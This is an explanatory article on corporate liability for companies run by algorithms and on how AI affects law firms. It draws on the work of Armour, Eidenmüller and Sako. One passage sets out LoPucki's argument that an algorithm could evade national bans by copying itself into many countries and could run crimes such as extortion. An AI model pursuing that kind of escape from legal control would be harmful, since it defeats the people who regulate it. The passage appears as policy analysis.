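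Armour and Eidenmüller prefer a fixed list of permitted goals to a licensing system in which an official admits only companies that seem socially acceptable. They argue that such discretion would make the outcome hard to predict, deter risky but worthwhile investment and allow arbitrary restrictions on business. A fixed list is more predictable, but it gives less protection against harm. The taxi company's goal of earning a lawful profit would surely be on the list, even though that goal is why it skips the safety measure. Winding up the company is also a mild threat when the owner can install the same software in a new one the next day.

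Their second proposal is to make the company strictly liable for algorithmic failure. Under a negligence rule, victims would get nothing when nobody had been careless, and judges would struggle to decide how careful an algorithm should be. A negligence rule also doesn't limit how much of a dangerous activity a company does. A taxi company that takes proper care pays for none of its accidents, so it ignores them when deciding how many miles to drive. Their proposal leaves each country to decide how much innovation to give up in exchange for strict liability.

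Strict liability alone does not solve the taxi problem. In the figures above, the company already pays for every accident, up to the amount it has, and it still saves only £50.

The authors also want to remove the development-risk defence in the EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985, which excuses producers for defects that nobody could have discovered. They say the defence turns strict liability into negligence in practice. This is somewhat overstated, because European judges consider the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, while the test for negligence is what a reasonable producer would have known. But the defence could matter a great deal for machine learning, where unexpected behaviour is common.

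The EU replaced the directive in 2024 and kept a narrower version of the defence that Armour and Eidenmüller had focused on. The new directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes defects easier to prove in complex cases. If a manufacturer keeps control of a product after sale, for instance through updates, the defence now also depends on what people could have discovered during that time. Member states may remove the defence for particular types of product if they can show a public interest.

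### Whether the software's supplier should pay

The directive makes manufacturers liable, but Armour and Eidenmüller would place the burden on the company that uses the algorithm. They call that company the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply, because it chooses the algorithm, decides how to use it and takes the profit.

The main alternative is to make the software supplier pay. Armour and Eidenmüller associate this option with Petrin (2019), whose *Corporate Management in the Age of AI* is a thought experiment about companies managed by AI. They object that the supplier is not the party that can avoid the harm at the lowest cost, and that courts would have to override the limits on liability in its contract with the company. The objection about contracts is weak when the victims are strangers, since a pedestrian has not agreed to the contract between a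 taxi company and its software supplier.

Their claim about costs also fits badly with their main example. In a footnote, they say the manufacturer is the least-cost avoider of accidents involving self-driving cars. A taxi company that buys its cars and software can decide where and when to drive, but it can't rewrite the braking system. Many businesses that now rent a general-purpose model from one of a few large developers are in the same position. Suppliers also tend to have more money than a company with a single taxi, which matters when the problem is that the defendant can't pay.

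*AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) is a general study of corporate liability for AI, not a reply to the essay, but it bears on the same choice. Petrin argues that people can usually trace harm to a failure in design, testing, deployment or supervision, and that responsibility will often lie with the developer, the manufacturer or the company using the AI. Petrin finds existing law largely sufficient for now, with two narrow gaps: harm that nobody could have foreseen even with reasonable care, and offences that require intent or knowledge, which perhaps no human involved had.

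Petrin also favours judging the company as a whole, without first looking for an individual at fault. That supports Armour and Eidenmüller's decision to hold the company itself responsible. But Petrin would hold the company to an objective standard of care, which is less demanding than strict liability and leaves the first gap open. Sharing liability between supplier and user according to what each controls seems more sensible than always holding the same one liable.

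### Compulsory insurance or liable shareholders

Armour and Eidenmüller prefer to solve the judgment-proof problem with compulsory insurance. A self-driving company could not register without proof of insurance, and the minimum cover would vary with its line of business.

Suppose each taxi company must insure itself for £2m. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, the premium should be about £4,000 a year, which is the expected harm. The safety measure costs £1,000 and would cut the premium to £2,000, so the company now buys it.

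This works only if premiums reflect risk. If the insurer charges every taxi company £4,000, the measure saves a company nothing, and even the original £50 incentive disappears because the insurer pays for the accident. The authors expect insurers to price the risk better than officials would. That is plausible for taxis, which produce plenty of accident data, but less so for a new kind of business with no record of claims. Insurers also depend on accidents happening independently, and one bad update could make a thousand taxis running the same software go wrong together.

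Insurance also brings back some of the discretion that the authors dislike in licensing, since a company that no insurer will cover cannot register. But insurers at least compete for customers and lose money if they misjudge the danger.

The alternative is to remove limited liability for this kind of harm. Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed in 1991 that shareholders should owe the victims of a company's torts a share of any unpaid damages in proportion to their holdings, with no upper limit. If a taxi company with £50,000 causes £2m of harm, a shareholder with 10% owes:

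(£2,000,000 − £50,000) × 10% = £195,000

A parent that owns the whole company owes £1.95m. Its expected loss from accidents is then the full £4,000 a year, so it has the right incentive to buy the safety measure, and no insurer has to calculate a premium.

Armour and Eidenmüller are cautious about making shareholders liable because limited liability helps risky new businesses raise money. They also expect owners to hide behind chains of foreign companies. Neither problem is serious when the owner is a well-known taxi group, so shareholder liability looks strongest for the subsidiaries they expect to see first. Insurance suits independent companies with scattered or untraceable owners. Legislators could also combine the two by making a parent company pay for harm above the insured amount.

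The essay does not address how owners could avoid both remedies if they apply only to companies without human directors. An owner could appoint a human director who approves whatever the software proposes. Rules that depend on how dangerous the business is, as motor insurance does, would be harder to evade.

### Algorithms that do not fear punishment

LoPucki thinks the danger goes well beyond unpaid damages. An algorithm can extort a ransom without owning a company, but it needs a legal identity to open a bank account, rent property or sue. Shawn Bayern saw little harm in giving it one, because an algorithm can already do these things through a single willing human. LoPucki replies that the human matters because there are limits to what almost anyone would do, and because a person can go to prison and is hard to copy.

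Copying also makes bans difficult. In LoPucki's example, ten countries each have a 90% chance of banning algorithmic companies, and an algorithm sets up a copy in each. On average one copy survives. If the countries decide independently, the chance that at least one survives is about 65%. LoPucki concludes that nobody should experiment with such companies, and doubts that governments can prevent them.

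Armour and Eidenmüller consider talk of a "threat to humanity" hyperbole. They do not answer LoPucki's argument in detail, but their remedies suggest a partial reply. LoPucki says that nobody can deter an algorithm from its goal, only from particular ways of reaching it. Deterring those may be enough for a company that trades openly for profit. The threat of prison does not affect the taxi algorithm, but it will buy the safety measure once a lower insurance premium makes it worth the money.

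The rules Armour and Eidenmüller propose would fail against an algorithm engaged in crime, which would not declare its goals or buy insurance. Enforcing the rules also depends on company registers. LoPucki points out that governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, so they could not tell which ones have no human in charge.

### The race to the bottom

Armour and Eidenmüller expected few countries to adopt their proposals soon. They predicted a race to the bottom, at least in the short run, because many governments want investment in AI and investors avoid strict rules. To stop companies from shopping for lax law, some countries apply the law of the place where managers actually run the business, but a self-driving company can arrange for its management to take place wherever it is registered. Armour and Eidenmüller called it naive to rely on voluntary cooperation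 between states and thought that only bodies such as the EU could impose common rules.

The EU has done less than they hoped. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, backed by compulsory insurance, which was close to the essay's proposal. The European Commission instead proposed a weaker, fault-based directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. That left the new product liability rules, which are aimed mainly at manufacturers.

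Armour and Eidenmüller advised Delaware not to join a race to the bottom. They suggested that it could offer AI businesses a useful legal framework and so head off stricter rules from elsewhere. In July 2026 Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, chief executive of the company Norm Ai, proposed something similar. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, describes their "artificial intelligence company", in which an AI agent would run daily affairs. The company would have a single human or corporate member and could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. Stan notes that Patibanda-Sanchez would run the scheme and that Nay founded the firm building it.

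According to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, several American states already recognise businesses governed through blockchain software, but Delaware's plan stands out because it would let AI agents serve as managers. In November 2026 the plan was still a draft and had not been introduced in the state legislature. James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, had already written to Delaware's governor on 26 October to ask for documents about it, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

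So far the race has been slower than Armour and Eidenmüller feared. Delaware is competing for a new kind of business, as they expected, but it proposes to start with a test under state supervision. The test could produce the accident and claims data that insurers would need to set premiums. But Quinn reports that, under the draft, the state's freedom of information law would not cover many of the records companies submit to regulators, which would make it harder for outsiders to learn what had gone wrong.

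## How AI changes the work of lawyers and law firms

From 2019 to 2021, Armour led "Unlocking the Potential of AI for English Law", an Oxford project on how AI was affecting lawyers and their firms. The University of Oxford announced £1.2m in funding for it from the Economic and Social Research Council, a public body. The partners included the law firms Slaughter and May and Allen & Overy, the data company Thomson Reuters, and the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales.

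The researchers worked in six strands, covering business models, AI in dispute resolution, new methods for automating legal reasoning, and how Britain's technology training for lawyers compared with that in the United States, Hong Kong and Singapore. The University of Oxford's *Unlocking the potential of AI for English Law* lists publications including a survey of solicitors, a report on court data and *Self-Driving Corporations?*.

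### Access to 400,000 judgments

English judgments were free to read online, but researchers could not download them in bulk. UKAuthority, a news site on public-sector technology, reported that the British and Irish Legal Information Institute (BAILII), the non-profit that publishes the judgments, had refused to allow this because it feared that developers would build systems to predict how each judge would decide.

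In December 2020 BAILII gave the Oxford team its whole collection of more than 400,000 cases for research, after more than a year of talks involving the Ministry of Justice and the judiciary. According to University of Oxford's *AI for English Law project granted unprecedented access*, no organisation had received such access before. The agreement rules out predicting how individual judges will decide cases. This protects judges from litigants who might try to steer a case towards a favourable judge, but similar analysis could also reveal whether like cases end differently before different judges.

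Armour hoped the agreement would become a model for others. The National Archives took over the publication of new judgments in 2022, and it licenses computer analysis of them.

### Which legal tasks AI can take over

In *AI-Enabled Business Models in Legal Services* (2020), Armour and Mari Sako, Professor of Management Studies at Oxford, argue from tasks to business models and then to organisations. They start with tasks because most jobs combine several, and software replaces particular ones.

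When a company wants to know which of its contracts are likely to cause disputes, lawyers define the problem, and data scientists and project managers choose and test a model. Lawyers and data scientists then prepare the contracts and label examples. The model sorts the rest, lawyers check the results, and a lawyer explains them to the client. The sorting replaces junior lawyers and paralegals who used to read the documents, but every other step needs people, many of whom are not lawyers.

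Labelling is expensive, so this kind of AI pays only on a large scale. Suppose that training a model costs £60,000, and that it cuts the cost of reviewing a contract from £20 to £5. The client breaks even at:

£60,000 ÷ (£20 − £5) = 4,000 contracts

Armour and Sako therefore expected AI to spread first in work for large companies. Their analysis, like the essay on self-driving corporations, was based on software that learns from labelled examples, so they thought human lawyers would keep handling one-off problems for the foreseeable future. They also expected lawyers to keep dealing with clients, because models had poor social understanding.

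### Four business models

The second step sets out four ways to make money from legal services. The first is traditional, and AI makes the other three possible or more attractive.

| Business model | What it sells | How it charges | What profit depends on | Best-suited firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal advisory | Advice tailored to one client's problem | By the hour | Trust, reputation and the number of junior lawyers per partner | Partnership |
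| Legal operations | Efficient handling of repeated work, such as contract review | Fixed fee | Skill in managing projects and processes | Company |
| Legal technology | Software | Subscription or licence | Patents, copyright and platforms | Company |
| Consulting | Advice on choosing technology and reorganising legal work | By the hour | Expertise in legal operations or technology | Less clear |

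The way a firm charges determines who gains from AI. If a job takes ten hours at £300 an hour, the client pays £3,000. If AI cuts the job to four hours, a firm that bills by the hour receives £1,200. A firm that agreed a fixed fee of £2,500 still receives £2,500, and the client saves £500 compared with the original hourly bill. The fixed-fee firm has a reason to buy the software, while the hourly firm needs enough extra work to fill the six hours it has lost.

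The third step matches the models to organisations. In a law partnership, senior lawyers own the firm and share its profits. Their reputations depend on junior lawyers' work, so they have good reason to check it, and the juniors work hard in the hope of becoming partners. This keeps agency costs low in a business whose main asset is its people. But partners usually decide by consensus, and a partner who retires in three years gains nothing from an investment that pays off in five. In a company, a board can decide faster, outside investors can supply money, and staff from any profession can receive shares.

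Armour and Sako describe three responses by law firms. Some stick to legal advice. Others buy technology and services from outside, though a supplier can raise its price once a firm has spent months training the supplier's system. A third group brings the new business in-house, usually in a subsidiary. The British firm DWF went furthest by making its law partnership a subsidiary of a company, which it listed on the London Stock Exchange in 2019. The private equity firm Inflexion bought DWF and ended the listing in 2023. DWF still had outside owners after the sale, but its example did not lead many other large law firms to go public.

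### Why law firms struggled to produce AI services

The project's largest study, *Augmented Lawyering* by Armour, Parnham and Sako, appeared in the *University of Illinois Law Review* in 2022. It combined a survey of solicitors with more than 50 interviews held between January 2019 and July 2020. The interviewees worked in law firms, companies' legal departments and "alternative legal service providers", businesses that do legal work without being traditional law firms.

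Armour and his co-authors distinguish two ways lawyers can work with AI. Consumers use the system's output, as when a partner relies on a machine's summary of 5,000 leases to advise a buyer. Producers help make the system work, for instance by labelling clauses or testing results, and do so in multidisciplinary teams with people such as data scientists and project managers.

Armour and colleagues found little sign that law partnerships were unable to raise enough money for technology, as earlier critics had argued. Large firms can borrow, and most license software instead of building it. The firms' difficulty was with people. Data scientists did not want to join a business that would never make them partners, and lawyers tended to undervalue what other professions contributed. A lawyer who learned to run AI projects risked falling behind colleagues who brought in fees. One in-house lawyer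 recalled partners on a conference panel asking, "Why should we innovate?" Practice groups also chose their own tools, which often did not work together.

Company legal departments found it easier to assemble mixed teams because they could draw on the rest of the business. But executives saw the departments as a cost and were reluctant to pay for legal software. The alternative providers had fewer of these problems. Most of their interviewees worked for companies that could raise outside money and promote non-lawyers to the top jobs.

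All the law firms interviewed had hundreds of partners, so the finding about money may not hold for small firms. Most of the organisations that agreed to take part also thought their use of AI had gone well, so the interviews are better evidence of how firms make AI work than of why others fail.

### What the survey shows

The survey ran from November 2019 to January 2020 and produced 353 valid responses, a response rate below 3.5%. Two-thirds of respondents worked in law firms and 28% in company legal departments. About half used AI, most often for legal research (27%). Only 2% used it to predict the outcome of litigation. The survey's definition of AI included "expert systems", which follow rules that people have written.

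Lawyers in multidisciplinary teams were much more likely to use it:

| Daily colleagues | Used AI | Did not use AI | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included technical or project specialists | 65 | 32 | 67% |
| Did not include them | 98 | 132 | 43% |

The odds of using AI are the number who use it divided by the number who do not. Comparing the two groups gives:

(65 ÷ 32) ÷ (98 ÷ 132) ≈ 2.7

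The odds were therefore about 2.7 times as high for lawyers in mixed teams, and still 2.4 times as high after Armour and colleagues adjusted for type of employer, years since qualification, use of other software, technology training and career plans. The sample was small, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 4.1.

The evidence about partnerships is weaker. In law firms, 28% of respondents worked in mixed teams, compared with 35% elsewhere, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The difference is clear only in the regressions, which compare lawyers with similar experience who use a similar number of other software tools. There, the odds of working in a mixed team were about half as high in law firms as elsewhere.

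The regressions in *Augmented Lawyering* do not support the claim in its introduction that lawyers in partnerships were significantly less likely to use AI. With all the controls included, the estimated odds of using AI were about 23% lower in law firms, but the estimate was uncertain enough to be consistent with no difference or with higher use. The survey therefore suggests that law firms were worse at forming mixed teams, but it does not show that their lawyers used less AI.

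The survey also cannot show that mixed teams cause lawyers to use AI. Armour and colleagues acknowledge that a firm may hire data scientists because it has already bought a system that needs them. Solicitors interested in technology may have been more willing to answer, which would make AI use look more common than it was.

### Why large firms remained partnerships

England and Wales is a good place to test whether the law was holding firms back, because the Legal Services Act 2007 allowed non-lawyers to own law firms. By February 2021, nearly 1,200 businesses held the necessary licence, compared with more than 10,000 law firms in total. Most of the law firms that had converted were small and served individuals, while large commercial firms had not converted.

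Armour and colleagues attribute this to the value of the firms' best advisers. If AI takes over routine work, those advisers can spend more time on difficult problems and become more valuable, so a firm has more reason to keep the structure that attracts them. It can buy the AI from someone else. They think inertia has become a less likely explanation over time. But their interviewees describe firms that decide slowly and by consensus, which is a reason to expect inertia to last.

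Parnham, Sako and Armour (2021) report in *AI-assisted lawtech*, a white paper on the project's findings, that most of the firms they interviewed bought AI software or developed it with a supplier instead of building it alone. One firm had seven people, six of them lawyers, spending half their time labelling data for a supplier. Few firms had more than 20 people working on innovation of any kind. Job advertisements from 2014 to 2020 showed growing but modest demand for technical skills, mostly in posts for non-lawyers.

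Some law firms refused to use one client's documents to train software used for another, and some clients asked for a discount in return for permission to use theirs. Only 3% of solicitors in law firms had recently trained in data analytics, while 71% wanted to do so within the next three years. Parnham and colleagues could not know how many actually would.

### Lawyers with language models

ChatGPT appeared in the same year as the published version of *Augmented Lawyering*. Because language models don't need labelled examples from the user, they remove much of the fixed cost that Armour and Sako describe, and some of the need for a multidisciplinary team. They also make it practical to use AI for one-off legal work.

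Controlled trials support the claim that AI makes lawyers more productive. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave 60 law students four tasks, some with GPT-4 and some without. GPT-4 saved them between 12% and 32% of their time but improved quality only slightly and unevenly. *AI-Powered Lawyering*, by Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025), reports a larger trial with six tasks and two newer tools, OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, and Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources. Both tools improved quality. Productivity, measured as quality per minute, rose in five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and by 38% to 115% with Vincent AI. Students using o1-preview also cited more invented material than students without AI, while those using Vincent AI cited about the same amount.

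These trials compare people who have AI with people who do not. Neither trial had a group in which the AI worked alone, so they do not show how much the person adds. Comparing AI alone with a person using AI matters more as models improve, and developers have long since replaced the models the students used.

Partnerships have adopted language models fairly quickly. Allen & Overy, one of the Oxford project's partners, announced in February 2023 that it was giving Harvey, an AI system for lawyers, to more than 3,500 of its lawyers. A firm's size seems to affect adoption more than its legal form does. In the American Bar Association's 2024 technology survey, 30% of respondents said their firms used AI, up from 11% a year earlier. The share was 46% in firms with at least 100 lawyers. Harvey's developer is a company backed by outside investors, which fits the prediction by Armour and colleagues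 that partnerships would mostly use AI made by companies.

Hourly billing has also lasted. Robert Couture of Harvard Law School's Center on the Legal Profession interviewed leaders of large American firms for *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Law Firms' Business Models* (2025). One firm had cut the time associates spent drafting a response to a routine complaint from 16 hours to a few minutes. Yet the firms did not expect to employ fewer lawyers, and most expected to keep billing by the hour. They planned to use the time saved for better or additional work.

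So far AI seems to be augmenting lawyers more than replacing them, but the evidence comes largely from firms' own expectations in 2025. When a task shrinks from 16 hours to a few minutes, little human work is left in it. If the same happens to most of what junior lawyers do, firms will need fewer of them unless clients buy much more legal work. Partnerships would then have trouble training future partners, who learn by doing the tasks that AI is taking over. *Augmented Lawyering* mentions this problem only briefly.

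### Courts and professional rules

Lawyers can work faster without justice becoming cheaper. Justin Curl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give three reasons in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*. Professional rules restrict who may give legal advice and own a law firm. Opposing sides can use their extra capacity against each other. And people, especially judges, must still make decisions at human speed.

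The second reason is the strongest one for doubting that bills will fall. Suppose each side in a lawsuit pays for 100 hours of work, and AI lets a lawyer do twice as much in an hour. If both sides keep their old workload, each pays for 50 hours. But if one side files twice as many arguments, the other has to answer them, so both pay for 100 hours again and the judge has twice as much to read. This applies less to drafting a will or reviewing a lease, where no opponent is trying to win.

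Courts also hold lawyers responsible for what AI writes. In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with two cases in which lawyers had cited non-existent authorities. In one, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on his client's research. The court warned that lawyers who mislead it in this way risk referral to their regulator or contempt proceedings. Checking citations takes up some of the time that AI saves, though better tools should reduce the checking.

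Some jurisdictions have loosened their rules on who can own law firms. Most American states still forbid lawyers to share fees with non-lawyers, but Arizona dropped its ban in 2021 and allowed the accounting firm KPMG to open a law firm there in 2025. Armour and colleagues had warned reformers not to expect too much from such changes, because large firms in England had mostly not used the same freedom.

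New entrants may make more use of it. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a company that uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. A litigator and a physicist founded it. The client has to approve each step, the system is not allowed to propose case law, and named solicitors remain responsible for its work. Garfield sells routine legal work at fixed prices, as in Armour and Sako's legal operations model, but it sells to small businesses. Armour and Sako had expected AI to serve large companies first.

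Armour and Sako's 2023 book chapter, *Lawtech: Leveling the Playing Field in Legal Services?*, considers who benefits. The earlier *Augmented Lawyering* calls it quite plausible that people who build and run legal AI will form separate professions if the rules on who may practise law change slowly. Lawyers would keep their monopoly on giving advice, but people outside the profession would provide more of the value that clients pay for.
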